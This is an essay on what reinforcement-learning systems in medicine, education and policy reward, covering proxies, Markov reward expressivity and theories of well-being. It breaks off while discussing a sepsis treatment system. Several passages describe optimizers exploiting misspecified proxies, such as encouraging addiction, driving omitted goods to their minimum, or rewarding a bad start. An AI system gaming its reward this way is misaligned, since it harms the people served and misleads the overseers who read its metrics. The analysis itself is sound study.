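# What to reward in personalized medicine, education and public policy: well-being, happiness, flourishing, virtue and democratic capacity

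## Personalization by reinforcement learning and the case for a normative reward

Personalization means choosing treatments, lessons, messages or services for each person from data about that person. A growing share of it uses reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards. Somebody has to decide what the reward measures, which on a video platform may be minutes watched. Hospitals, schools and welfare offices have purposes other than holding attention, and some authors argue that a learning system used there must reward a human good, such as well-being, happiness, flourishing, virtue or the capacity to take part in democratic life. Such a reward is normative because defining it requires a view of what is good for people. The proposal raises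 the separate questions of whether any measure captures the good it is named after and who may decide which good to reward.

### An app that prompts a patient

Take a phone app for someone with high blood pressure. Each morning it either sends a message suggesting a walk or stays silent. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, set out the standard vocabulary for such a case. The *state* is the information about the patient's situation at the moment of choice, such as yesterday's steps, the weather and the number of messages already sent this week. The *action* is to prompt or not to prompt. The *reward* is the number that comes back afterwards, for instance the steps the patient walked that day, and the rule that produces this number is the *reward function*. The *decision rule* fixes which action the app takes in which state. (Technical papers call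 it a "policy", which has nothing to do with public policy.)

What the app learns to make large is the *return*, the sum of rewards over time. Later rewards usually count for less, which a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 expresses:

return = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ matters because a prompt that helps today can do harm tomorrow. Suppose a quiet day is worth 10 points, a prompt adds 2 points that day, and the annoyance it causes takes 3 points off the next day. With γ = 0, the app counts only today's points and sends the prompt, because 12 is more than 10. With γ = 0.9, the two days total 12 + 0.9 × 7 = 18.3 with the prompt and 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19 without it, so the app learns not to send it. Gazi and colleagues give the effective horizon as 1/(1 − γ), so at γ = 0.9 the app in effect plans about ten days ahead.

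The same trade-off shaped HeartSteps, a physical-activity app. Researchers have tested it in four trials since 2015, according to *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (2026). *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes the second version, which chose five times a day whether to send a suggestion to people with stage 1 hypertension. The state included location, temperature and recent activity. The reward was the logarithm of the steps a person took in the next 30 minutes. Using the logarithm already reflects a judgement about what matters, because going from 100 steps to 200 earns the same reward as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

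In the first HeartSteps trial, suggestions became less effective the longer people stayed in the study. Liao and colleagues therefore kept a running tally of recent messages, which fell by 5% at each decision time and rose by one after each message, and used it to estimate how much one more message would reduce later activity. The app then sent a suggestion with a probability equal to the current estimated probability that the immediate benefit exceeded this reduction. Choosing partly at random allows *exploration*, trying actions that do not currently look best in order to learn more about them.

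The DIAMANTE trial comes closest to the daily app. Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, recruited people with diabetes and symptoms of depression. Each morning an algorithm picked the types of message most likely to raise that day's step count, with "no message" among the options. Among the 168 people in the analysis, daily steps rose over 24 weeks by 19% with messages chosen by the algorithm, 1.6% with messages chosen at random, and 3.9% with only a weekly question about mood. The algorithm withheld the motivational message 9% of the time, compared with 24% under random choice. So the technique can increase what it is rewarded for, which here was recorded steps.

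### Why companies reward engagement

Commercial platforms mostly reward engagement, such as clicks, time spent and return visits. In *Taking the Person Seriously*, Greene, Shmueli and Ray (2023) explain that designers want revenue but cannot measure it after every recommendation, so they reward something that tends to rise with it. Engagement is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the actual goal. It is also easy to collect, because users produce clicks and pauses all day without filling in a form. A system that maximizes only the immediate response may drive people away in the long run, but reinforcement learning can optimize over a longer period and reward retention as well. TikTok, on their account, wants more daily active users and optimizes for both time spent and retention.

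Instagram's Explore page, a case study in Greene and Shmueli's *How Personal Is Machine Learning Personalization?* (2019), shows how much discretion this leaves to the company. A neural network predicted how likely a user was to like a post, save it or ask for fewer posts of its kind. Explore then ranked posts by a weighted sum of these predictions. Engineers set the weights based on their own assumptions about what users wanted.

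Meta's more recent social chatbots rely on a longer chain of proxies. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) state the goal as broader and deeper user engagement. Developers cannot train a model directly on engagement because it is a statistic over many people's behaviour, so Meta trained a reward model mainly on the judgements of paid annotators, who compared alternative replies and marked the more engaging one. In week-long tests on real users, seven of eight new versions raised engagement, the best by 19.4% in depth. The annotators' preferences were a proxy for engagement, which was itself a proxy for the product's value to the company or its users. Nie and colleagues describe conversations on the service as centred on "entertainment, social connections and well-being", but they assess their models on steerability, safety and engagement.

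### The argument of Greene, Shmueli and Ray

Greene and colleagues contrast such platforms with medicine, education and public policy. They write that a commercial platform has few enforceable duties of safety or outside accountability, and that its reward function need reflect only the company's own interest. Doctors and teachers, by comparison, need specialized training and accreditation and must meet high standards of care. A medical association can sanction members who break its code, and an injured patient can sue. In a democracy, policymakers are accountable to voters and subject to disclosure rules. These domains also assume some idea of a good person or a good society. The goal of medicine is the best possible health of the patient. The goal of education, in what they call one prominent Western view, is to develop citizens who can think reflectively and take part in democracy.

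From this they conclude that reward functions in medicine, education and public policy would "by necessity" include some measure of well-being, flourishing, virtue, happiness or capacity for democratic participation. Set out as premises, the argument runs:

1. Medicine, education and public policy each exist to serve a good.
2. A learning system pursues only what its reward function scores.
3. So a system that acts for one of these domains must have a measure of that domain's good in its reward.

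The second premise draws on their discussion of platforms. When a proxy differs from the true goal, a system that maximizes the proxy can exploit the difference, for example by encouraging addictive use because addicted users click more. The premise also applies to medicine. A nurse told to raise a patient's step count would still notice that the patient was limping and tell him to rest. An app with the same goal would keep prompting him to walk unless the limp lowered its reward or someone had built in a rule about limping.

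Greene and colleagues make this claim tentatively. They introduce it with "arguably", in a section they present as a preliminary analysis, and they don't define the five goods. They end the list of goods with "respectively" after discussing only three domains, so it is unclear which good belongs to which domain. They also leave open how to translate these goods into a reward function, especially in education, where they see unresolved conflicts over values and the purpose of education. This is in some tension with their remark, one paragraph earlier, that there is more consensus about legitimate goals in all three domains than in business. Elsewhere in the article, they ask whether users might help to specify the reward and endorse it on reflection, but leave the question to later research.

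### Five goods that can come apart

The differences between the five goods matter when someone writes the reward function. Suppose the patient with the blood-pressure app has given up all activity. He ignores most of the app's messages, no longer meets the friends he used to walk with, spends his days comfortably at home and is content.

| Good | Meaning | The contented, inactive patient |
|---|---|---|
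| Happiness | How a person feels over time | High, since most of his days feel pleasant |
| Well-being | How well a life goes for the person who lives it | Disputed: high if pleasant feeling is all that counts, lower if health or achievement counts as well |
| Flourishing | Doing well across several goods at once, such as health, meaning, character and relationships | Low, since his health and friendships are slipping |
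| Virtue | A stable disposition to act well for the right reasons | Unclear: he may be as honest and kind as ever, and walking only because a phone buzzes would not make him more self-disciplined |
| Democratic capacity | The knowledge, skills, dispositions and opportunities a person needs to take part in self-government | Mixed: he knows as much as before but no longer gets to public meetings |

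Happiness also differs from *life satisfaction*, a person's own rating of their life as a whole, usually from 0 to 10. The patient may enjoy nearly every afternoon and still rate his life a 5.

If the reward were his daily mood and the messages irritated him, the app would learn to stop sending them. If the reward were his step count, it would keep sending the messages that occasionally got him walking. If the reward were a flourishing score, its behaviour would depend on how much contentment the designers were willing to trade for a gain in health, and someone would have to quantify that trade-off.

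### From an aim to a measure

One doubtful inference in the argument is from "medicine aims at this good" to "this good can be measured". It raises the problem of *construct validity*, the degree to which a measure captures what it is supposed to measure. Even simple measures can fall short. In DIAMANTE, the participants' own phones counted their steps, and Aguilera and colleagues gave no instructions about when or where to carry them. A higher count could mean that people walked more or that they carried their phones more, and a daily message about yesterday's total might encourage both. Even an accurate step count would measure walking rather than health. The participants were patients with symptoms of depression, but the trial's primary outcome was the step count.

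Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence*, similarly rewarded a messaging algorithm when electronic bottle caps indicated that diabetes patients had taken their pills. After adjustment, adherence was 13.6 percentage points higher in the group that received the algorithm's messages than in the control group, but the trial had only 60 people and the margin of error was wide (1.7 to 27.1 points). The trial used the same bottles to determine the reward and to measure its main result. The caps can register that a bottle was opened, but not whether the patient swallowed the pill or whether their blood sugar improved.

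Personalization can look less effective when researchers measure the condition it is meant to improve. In *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning*, Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues (2025) gave 1,121 adults either messages chosen by an algorithm, messages without that personalization, or only mood-monitoring messages. Symptoms of depression fell by 25% across the groups, with no statistically significant differences in depression scores between them. Without the comparison groups, the fall would have looked like an effect of the algorithm.

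The HeartSteps researchers have changed what they reward. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a nine-month trial, due to start in autumn 2026, in which the target is a weekly questionnaire on how participants feel about being physically active, and steps are only an intermediate sign. This gives the algorithm much less feedback, because twelve decisions share one weekly score, and when a participant does not complete the full questionnaire, the algorithm learns from an estimate of the answer.

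The questionnaire serves as a proxy for lasting activity, because people who feel better about exercise tend to keep exercising. It may measure feelings about exercise very well and still be a poor measure of happiness, since a contented but sedentary patient could score badly on it. A measure has construct validity only for a particular construct, and "some measure of well-being" does not specify one.

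### From a measure to a reward

The other doubtful step is the inference from "this good matters" to "this good belongs in the reward". HeartSteps is a counterexample. The app may not send a suggestion when the phone's sensors indicate that a participant might be driving. Road safety matters more than half an hour's steps, but the reward function has no term for it. The system instead treats safety as a *constraint*, a limit it may not cross no matter how much reward it would gain.

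People can also leave a good out of the reward and use it as an *audit measure*, an outcome they monitor to judge a system without training the system on it. A clinic could survey its patients' well-being every few months and withdraw the app if the scores fell. Training would not have rewarded the app for raising the scores in ways that didn't help the patients.

The conclusion can therefore fail even if the second premise is true. A learning system optimizes only what its reward scores, but people can pursue other aims by setting limits on the system, checking its results and switching it off. Most of the professional safeguards that Greene and colleagues list work this way. Informed consent and malpractice law limit what a doctor may do in pursuit of health, but nobody asks the doctor to maximize either of them. Some of the ethical problems that Greene and colleagues raise would also remain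 under any reward. They compare a platform's random exploration to giving unlucky users sugar pills, and a medical app with a better goal would still explore. In the trial that Liu and colleagues plan, the probability of sending a suggestion to an available participant stays between 10% and 90% even when the algorithm strongly favours one choice. Consent can make that acceptable in a way that no extra term in the reward function could.

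A defender of the argument can reasonably reply that constraints rule out only some actions, and that the system still maximizes its proxy among the rest. An app that may not prompt people while they drive, for example, can still exhaust everyone else with prompts. An audit detects harm only after patients have suffered it, and it helps only if someone with the authority to act reads the results. The strength of this reply depends on the good in question and on whether a single number after each step can represent that good at all.

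## What a reward function can express

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed that all "goals and purposes" amount to maximizing the expected sum of rewards, where each reward is a single number (a *scalar*) received after each step. "Expected" means averaged over chance. If this *reward hypothesis* is true, some reward function could represent well-being or virtue, though they may still be hard to measure.

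*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out when the reward hypothesis is true. It treats a goal as a set of preferences over *histories*, which are full records of what happened and what the system did. The preferences also cover gambles between histories, because the outcome of a treatment or a lesson is uncertain. The reward must be *Markov*, meaning it depends only on the latest step. The paper proves that a Markov reward can reproduce the preferences if and only if those preferences meet five conditions.

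### Five conditions on a goal

*Completeness* requires that, for every pair of histories, either one is better or the two are equally good. A teacher may have no verdict on whether a year that made a pupil more honest was better than a year that made her better at mathematics. The teacher doesn't think the two years are exactly equal either, because if they were, one extra mark in mathematics would be enough to make the mathematics year better, and it isn't. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as virtues that may be incomparable in this way. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward function can encode only goals that involve no incomparability or incommensurability (the lack of a common unit for two goods). A designer can always impose a ranking on the two years, but that ranking would reflect the designer's judgment rather than the teacher's.

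*Transitivity* rules out preferences that run in a circle. Suppose a parent comparing two schools prefers the one that wins on at least two of three criteria: teaching, friends and distance. School A ranks first on teaching, third on friends and second on distance. B ranks second, first and third, and C ranks third, second and first. The parent then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Weighing the criteria instead of counting wins can avoid the circle, but that requires weights the parent may never have had.

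*Independence* means that if one outcome is better than another, it stays better when each is mixed with the same chance of some third outcome. The economist Peter Diamond popularized a type of case that challenges this. Suppose a clinic has one place on a programme and two equally needy patients, Ann and Ben, and it is equally good for either to get the place. Independence implies that tossing a coin is no better than giving the place to Ann, yet many people think the toss is fairer. One reply is to include the procedure in the history, so that "Ann won the toss" and "the clinic picked Ann" count as different outcomes.

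*Continuity* requires that for any best, middle and worst outcome, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. A patient who drives to the dermatologist accepts a small risk of death in return for clearer skin, even if she says she would accept none. The condition is harder to defend for goods that people treat as inviolable, such as a patient's consent to surgery.

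Bowling and colleagues show that limits on averages can violate both independence and continuity. Suppose a clinic wants the greatest benefit with side effects in no more than 5% of patients. Treatment A has a benefit of 3 and side effects in 4% of patients, and treatment B has a benefit of 6 and side effects in 8%, so the clinic prefers A. But if half the patients receive no treatment, and so have no benefit or side effects, giving A to the other half yields an average benefit of 1.5, while giving them B yields 3 with side effects in 4% of all patients. The clinic now prefers B. This reversal violates independence. A flat ban on an action doesn't cause this problem. For example, HeartSteps rules out suggestions to people who may be driving, and an ordinary reward can still rank the remaining choices.

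The fifth condition, *temporal γ-indifference*, limits how the past can affect preferences about the future. If the same afternoon precedes two possible evenings, it may shrink the difference in value between them by the discount factor γ, but it may not widen or reverse that difference. People's preferences often violate this. After an ordinary afternoon, a patient may prefer a quiet evening to a visit from her brother, but if they quarrelled that afternoon, she may much prefer the visit because it would let them make up. Bowling and colleagues allow γ to vary from step to step, so their condition is looser than one with the fixed γ that most systems use.

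Preferences that meet only the first four conditions can still be represented by numerical scores, but each score applies to a whole history. The reward for a step is how much that step changes the score of the history so far. Bowling and colleagues point out that computing this reward generally requires a complete memory of the past, which a real system may not be able to keep.

Psychologists have long documented that people choose inconsistently. Bowling and colleagues argue that this does not refute the hypothesis, because a goal differs from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. This distinction accounts for a dieter who wants to lose weight and keeps eating cake, but it helps less with the teacher, whose difficulty lies in the goal itself.

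### Goals beyond the reach of a step-by-step reward

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues had already found tasks that no Markov reward can express. One is to walk across a grid always in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Another resembles a familiar clinical task. Suppose the blood-pressure app decides once on Saturday and once on Sunday whether to prompt, and the doctor wants exactly one prompt per weekend, on either day. Both acceptable plans must earn the highest return. Any choice that is part of a best plan must earn at least as much as the alternative. Prompting on Saturday and staying silent on Saturday are each part of a best plan, so they must earn the same. The same reasoning applies to Sunday, so prompting twice, or not at all, earns exactly as much as prompting once.

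The task becomes easy if the state records whether the app has already prompted that weekend. Bowling and colleagues say such tasks violate their fifth condition, and adding information to the state can often fix the violation.

Abel and colleagues also checked how common such tasks are. In small artificial environments, most with four states and three actions, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable decision rules for each setting and tested whether a reward could make exactly those rules best. In nearly every setting, this was possible for only some of the sets, and the share fell as the acceptable rules became less alike. The percentages don't apply directly to somewhere as complex as a hospital ward, but the failures are not limited to examples designed to produce them.

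"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" also proves that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward expresses it in all of them. Patients respond differently to the same message, so in this formal sense each patient is a different environment. A designer may therefore be able to write a suitable reward for any one patient but not one that suits them all.

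Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study goals that combine several rewards, one for each good or each person. They prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce such a goal only if the goal amounts to a weighted sum with fixed weights. If an hour of company is worth as much as walking 500 steps for a lonely patient, it must then be worth the same for a sociable one. Apart from degenerate cases, the fixed weights exclude rules such as "health first, and comfort only to break ties", "get each good above a minimum" and "do the best for whoever is worst off". Choosing the weights is also a problem for indices of flourishing.

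A weighted sum of people's well-being cannot always represent a rule that puts the worst-off person first. Suppose a service can choose among three plans for Ann and Ben. The first gives Ann 10 points of well-being and Ben 0, the second gives Ann 0 and Ben 10, and the third gives each of them 4. Someone who puts the worst-off person first would pick the third plan. With equal weights of one half, the plans score 5, 5 and 4. Shifting weight towards Ann raises the first plan's score, and shifting it towards Ben raises the second's, so no weights select the third. A coin toss between the first two plans would give each person 5 on average, but one of them would still get 0.

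Attitudes to risk are similarly hard to express. A patient may prefer a treatment that brings a certain 5 points of benefit to one with an equal chance of bringing 11 or 0, even though the second averages 5.5. Economists describe such caution with a curve that flattens as the total benefit rises. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no Markov reward can in general apply such a curve to the return. The logarithm in HeartSteps applies to each half-hour separately, so it does not build in caution about the year's total.

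Skalse and Abate also consider modal goals, which concern what a person *could* do. Their example is an instruction to always be able to return to the starting point, which a system can satisfy without ever going back. A reward scores what happens, but some of the goods in question concern ability and opportunity. A citizen who could speak at a public meeting has something valuable even on the evenings she stays at home. A designer who knows the environment in detail can write an ordinary reward that lists every situation that leaves the option open. But no such list works in every environment, and designers use a learning system so that they don't have to know the environment in advance.

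These results depend on a strict standard, since Skalse and Abate say a reward expresses a goal only if it ranks all decision rules correctly, including the mediocre ones. Some Markov reward can always make one particular rule come out best, provided that rule makes a definite choice in each state. For Ann and Ben, the designer could award 1 point for the third plan and 0 for the others. But the designer would then have to know already which plan is best, which the system was supposed to work out. Skalse and Abate defend the stricter standard by arguing that training in a complex environment usually stops short of the best rule, so the order of the others matters. They leave open how much is lost when a simple reward approximates a goal it cannot express.

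### One number or several

The same issue arose in a dispute about general intelligence. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can arise from maximizing reward in a rich environment. They distinguish this claim from the reward hypothesis, which concerns what goals a reward can represent. But they also say that a single scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and attitudes to risk, and they regard methods designed for multiple objectives as solutions to special cases.

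Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, answer that scalar reward is a special case of vector reward, not the reverse. A *vector reward* is a list of numbers, one per objective, and a scalar is a list with one entry. They also note that weighted sums can miss acceptable compromises entirely, as happened with the third plan for Ann and Ben.

The proofs support Vamplew and colleagues on weighted sums. Silver and colleagues are right about risk in some environments, such as those where the whole reward arrives at the end and the designer can reshape it, but Skalse and Abate's theorem rules out a method that works in every environment. Neither point refutes the claim that reward maximization produces intelligence, because that claim is about abilities. As an example of social intelligence, Silver and colleagues imagine a kitchen robot that is rewarded for cleanliness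 and learns to encourage young children to make less mess. A parent might agree that the robot was clever but still object that messy play is good for children.

In medicine or education, the practical argument for using several numbers is stronger than the argument about intelligence. Vamplew and colleagues argue that people cannot be expected to specify the right trade-off on the first attempt, since they disagree about ethics and their priorities change. They propose that a system learn a set of decision rules suited to different trade-offs. A human overseer picks one, reviews the results and, if necessary, switches to another without retraining the system. If patients complained of exhaustion, a clinic could switch to a rule that gives more weight to rest. Separate scores also let the system report how much rest it gave up for how much activity, while a single score lets it report only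 that its action had the highest value.

*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) adds a formal result in favour of vector rewards. For any set of decision rules that make a definite choice in each state, some vector reward picks out that set. For the weekend app, it would be enough to count prompts and silences separately and require at least one of each.

Scoring goods separately postpones the choice between them but doesn't remove it. On Saturday morning the app must still either prompt or stay silent, so it needs a way to decide. In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) favour vector rewards because a single score hides moral trade-offs, but they concede that the choice among the resulting decision rules remains underdetermined. They also ask whether ethical guidance must eventually be reduced to a single score anyway. With a vector,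 the trade-off stays visible, people can revise it, and it need not be a fixed exchange rate.

### Does a life add up?

Adding up scores over time is a substantive assumption, even for a single good and a single person. David Velleman argues against it in *Well-Being and Time*. He describes one life that begins in deprivation and climbs through struggle to success and a peaceful retirement, and another that begins in bliss and slides into misery. Both contain the same total amount of momentary well-being. He thinks most people would judge the rising life better. If they are right, the value of a life is not the sum of the well-being at each moment.

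Four scores per life are enough to compare the standard returns of a rising life and a declining one. In this example, the rising life scores 2, 4, 6 and 8 in its four quarters, and the declining life scores 8, 6, 4 and 2. The last column of the table adds half a point for every point of improvement on the previous quarter and deducts half a point for every point of decline.

| Life | Plain sum | Return with γ = 0.9 | Return with γ = 0.9 and the bonus |
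|---|---|---|---|
| Rising: 2, 4, 6, 8 | 20 | 16.3 | 18.7 |
| Declining: 8, 6, 4, 2 | 20 | 18.1 | 15.7 |

The plain sum is the same for both lives. The discounted return is higher for the declining life because it gives early happiness more weight, so a system trained on it would favour the life that most people, on Velleman's account, consider worse. This hardly matters for an app that plans ten days ahead, but it would matter a good deal for a school system that tried to maximize well-being over a pupil's lifetime.

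The bonus restores the intuitive order and requires adding only the previous score to the state. But a large enough bonus would reward the system for giving people a bad start. Making the first quarter one point worse reduces the system's reward by one point but increases the next quarter's improvement by one point. With a bonus of half a point per point of improvement, the gain is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, which is less than the point lost. With a bonus of 1.2, the gain would be 1.08, which is more than the point lost.

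The bonus also fails to capture Velleman's explanation, which is that later events change the meaning of earlier ones. He denies that late goods count for more merely because they come late. He imagines a politician whose years of toil end in electoral victory, and the same man instead winning the lottery and retiring young. His well-being might rise by the same amount at the same moment in both cases, but the victory would vindicate his earlier effort and the lottery would make it superfluous. Similarly, ten troubled years of marriage may be the foundation of a happy one or a waste before a happy second marriage. No formula applied to the four scores can distinguish these lives.

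Velleman claims only that it is reasonable to judge the rising life better, a judgement that an additive view rules out from the start. Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, also finds it plausible that an upward slope makes a life better, and asks what could explain it. By contrast, *A new well-being atomism* defends the view that a life's value depends solely on the value of each of its moments, and proposes an account of momentary well-being broad enough to include what critics say such a view leaves out. For instance, one could count the vindication of past effort as part of what makes the moment of victory good. The life's value could then again be the sum of its momentary scores, but whoever scored the politician's election night would need to know about the years before it.

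In principle, then, a state that includes enough history can meet the objection, as it did for the weekend app. But the number of possible histories grows quickly. An app that decides once a day whether to prompt can produce more than a billion different sequences of prompts in 30 days, even without counting the patient's responses. Abel and colleagues give this growth as one reason to doubt that rewards based on full histories are a reasonable target for learning, since the system will almost never see the same history twice. Designers therefore summarize the past, as the HeartSteps researchers did with their running tally of recent messages. A tally can capture annoyance that fades over a few days, but nobody has a comparable summary for whether a hardship later proved worthwhile, and the person who went through it may not know for years.

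### Goods left out of the reward

A reward can also fail in a simpler way, by leaving something out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) analysed what happens when a person cares about several attributes of the world and the system's reward includes only some of them. In their model, the person always benefits from more of any attribute, all attributes draw on the same limited resources, and each has a minimum level. If the system optimizes far enough, it pushes every attribute missing from the reward down to its minimum, because any resources used for it could have increased the reward instead. They also give conditions under which the person ends up arbitrarily badly off overall.

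Suppose a pupil divides ten hours a week between practising skills (s hours) and following her own curiosity (c hours), and that the value of her week is √s + √c. Each extra hour of an activity then adds less than the one before. An even split gives √5 + √5 = 4.47. A tutoring system rewarded only for skill assigns all ten hours to practice, which gives √10 + 0 = 3.16. Compared with the even split, this raises her skill score, √s, from 2.24 to 3.16 but lowers the value of her week by 29%. A headteacher who saw only the skill score would report a 41% improvement.

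The system may even do good at first. If the pupil had started with two hours of practice and eight of free exploration, her week would have been worth 4.24. Moving her towards an even split would improve both her skill score and her week as a whole. Beyond that point, more practice would keep raising her skill score but make her week worse, and the skill score alone would not show the change. A short pilot might end before then, while the system was still doing good.

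Including curiosity in the reward helps, even with a poorly chosen weight. If skill counts four times as much as curiosity (0.8√s + 0.2√c), the system assigns about 9.4 hours to practice and 0.6 to curiosity, for a true value of 3.83. But the form of the reward also matters. A reward that adds up weighted hours, such as 0.6s + 0.4c, includes both goods but still assigns all ten hours to practice, because an hour of practice always adds more to the reward than an hour of curiosity.

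This result depends on the model's assumptions. If curiosity made practice more productive, a system rewarded for skill would have a reason to protect it. If practice and curiosity did not compete for the same hours, the system would gain nothing by cutting curiosity. A weak system, or one with little control over the timetable, might never move the pupil far from where they began. The theorem describes a tendency under strong optimization, so it does not predict that every incomplete reward will ruin what it omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine remedies, including letting people update the reward as they see the results.

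*Goodhart's law* is the broader principle that a measure tends to stop being a reliable guide once people or machines aim at it. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down when governments use them for control. One cause is that the measure omits some goods. Another is that people can manipulate the measure, as when someone raises a step count by carrying the phone more. A third cause is chance. If a school tries fifty lesson plans and keeps the one with the highest test scores, that plan's scores are probably due in part to luck and will probably be lower next year.

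Length of stay in hospitals is an example close to the theorem. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, warns that this obvious measure of efficient care can reward premature discharge. Patients who recover quickly leave sooner, so in ordinary records a short stay may be a sign of good treatment. But a system that controls discharge can shorten the stay without improving the treatment, and a short stay is then no longer a sign of good treatment.

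### Reward term, constraint or audit measure

A good can serve as a reward term, a constraint or an audit measure, and the results above give some guidance on which role fits. A *reward term* suits goods that people can measure soon after each decision and are willing to trade against each other, such as comfort and activity. The measure must also stay accurate when a system optimizes for it. Zhao notes that the weights in a composite reward embed judgements about timing, severity and trade-offs, and recommends testing how far the learned decision rule changes when the weights do. If a small change in the weight on comfort turns an app that rarely prompts into one that prompts daily, the designers don't yet know precisely enough how they want to trade comfort against activity.

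A *constraint* suits priorities and minimum levels, which weighted sums cannot express. If the timetable reserved two hours for curiosity, the skill-driven tutor would have eight left for practice, and the pupil's week would be worth √8 + √2 = 4.24, recovering most of the shortfall from the maximum of 4.47. This would require setting a minimum for curiosity, but no exchange rate between curiosity and skill. The system will usually provide no more than the minimum, though, even if that minimum was badly chosen.

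Designers sometimes imitate a constraint with a very large penalty. Zhao advises against this for hard clinical exclusions, because the system may violate them when the expected benefit exceeds the expected penalty. If the penalty for treating someone without consent is 1,000 points, an action with a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so has an expected penalty of only 0.1 points, and any larger benefit outweighs it. A limit on the average number of violations can also allow some, which is a problem when a single violation is grave. Zhao suggests using rules to block particular actions and letting clinicians overrule the system.

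An *audit*, which plays no part in training, suits goods that appear slowly or depend on how a long period of life fits together, and measures that a system could easily game. Ghasemi and Crowley suggest one such test for the virtues of artificial agents. They would score how often an agent shows a trait such as honesty, change its incentives, and see what fraction of the trait remains. Teachers could use the same test with pupils. If a girl reads five books a month while an app gives her points and one a month after the points stop, a fifth of the habit remains.

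A good can have more than one of these roles. A clinic might reward pain relief, forbid doses above a safe maximum, and interview patients a year later about whether the treatment left them better able to live as they wished. But if it tested twenty versions of the system and kept the one whose patients gave the best answers, it would be selecting for good answers much as training selects for high reward, and Goodhart's law would apply to the interviews too.

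## Well-being and health: the reward in medicine

Doctors treat patients to improve their lives, but a computer can learn only from data that hospitals and phones record. Designers of medical systems have therefore rewarded survival, organ function, blood pressure, seconds of tooth-brushing and the opening of an app. How well each of these represents well-being depends on what well-being is. Philosophers disagree about that, which matters most when a treatment improves one part of a patient's life but worsens another.

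### What to record about one patient

Suppose Rosa, who is 70 and has cancer, must choose between two drugs. The stronger one would give her about five more years, with nausea and fatigue for most of that time. The milder one would give her about four years with few side effects. Since Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), philosophers have usually sorted theories of well-being into three families, and the hospital would record something different about Rosa depending on which family it used.

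*Hedonism* is the view that a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain in it. A hedonist would have Rosa rate how she feels on her phone several times a day, and would add up the ratings over the time she has left. By this measure, the stronger drug is better only if an average day on it is more than 80% as pleasant as a day on the milder one, since 5 × 0.8 = 4. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that would give its user a lifetime of pleasant illusions. Many people say they would refuse to use it, so they seem to care about more than how their lives feel. Similarly, Rosa's mood scores could be high even if her doctors were keeping her cheerful with false reports about her tumour.

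According to *desire-satisfaction* theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants or, in many versions, what she would want if she were well informed. The hospital would then list Rosa's aims and check whether each came about. If she wants above all to see her grandson finish school in four and a half years, the stronger drug may be better for her even if most days on it are unpleasant. But people who have been ill for a long time may stop wanting things they no longer expect to get, and a system that scored satisfied desires would record that as progress.

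*Objective-list* theories hold that some things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for a person whether or not she enjoys or wants them. The hospital would record whether Rosa still sees her friends and can still do work she values. The milder drug would probably do better by this measure if fatigue kept her at home. But somebody has to draw up the list, and Rosa may not care about everything on it.

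The three families often agree. Severe pain is unpleasant, unwanted and gets in the way of friendship and work, so all of them favour relieving it. They disagree about Rosa's choice because she has to choose between more time and more comfort.

The philosopher Anna Alexandrova, in *A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being* (2017), doubts that one theory of well-being should settle every case. She argues that the right notion depends on the context, and that scientists need narrower accounts, such as one of children's well-being. On this view, an intensive-care doctor who asks how Rosa is doing may properly mean whether she will live, while a hospice nurse may mean whether she is in pain, frightened or alone. Designers can then build a reward for one ward without first settling a philosophical dispute, but they can easily pick whichever notion fits the data they have. Patients also move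 between contexts, and someone may leave intensive care alive but with a poor memory and failing kidneys.

### Survival as the reward

The choice of theory seems to matter least in intensive care, because a patient who dies loses pleasure, the chance to fulfil her aims and everything an objective-list theory counts as good. Much of the research has been on sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with fluids and *vasopressors*, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels, but disagree about how much of each to give.

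In 2018 Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented a system for this decision, the AI Clinician, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. It learned from the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients in Boston. The system split each stay into four-hour blocks, assigned the patient's condition in each block to one of 750 states, and suggested doses of fluid and vasopressor (*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*). Returns ranged from −100 to +100, and Komorowski and colleagues treated maximizing the return as maximizing expected survival at 90 days. If survival earns +100 and death −100, a state from which 80% of patients survive is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60, before discounting.

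Hospitals record deaths reliably, and almost everyone agrees that fewer are better. But a reward based only on survival gives the same score to a patient who walks home and to one who never lives independently again. It also comes late, so if a patient is treated for three days, a single outcome has to be used to judge 18 pairs of doses, one pair for each four-hour block.

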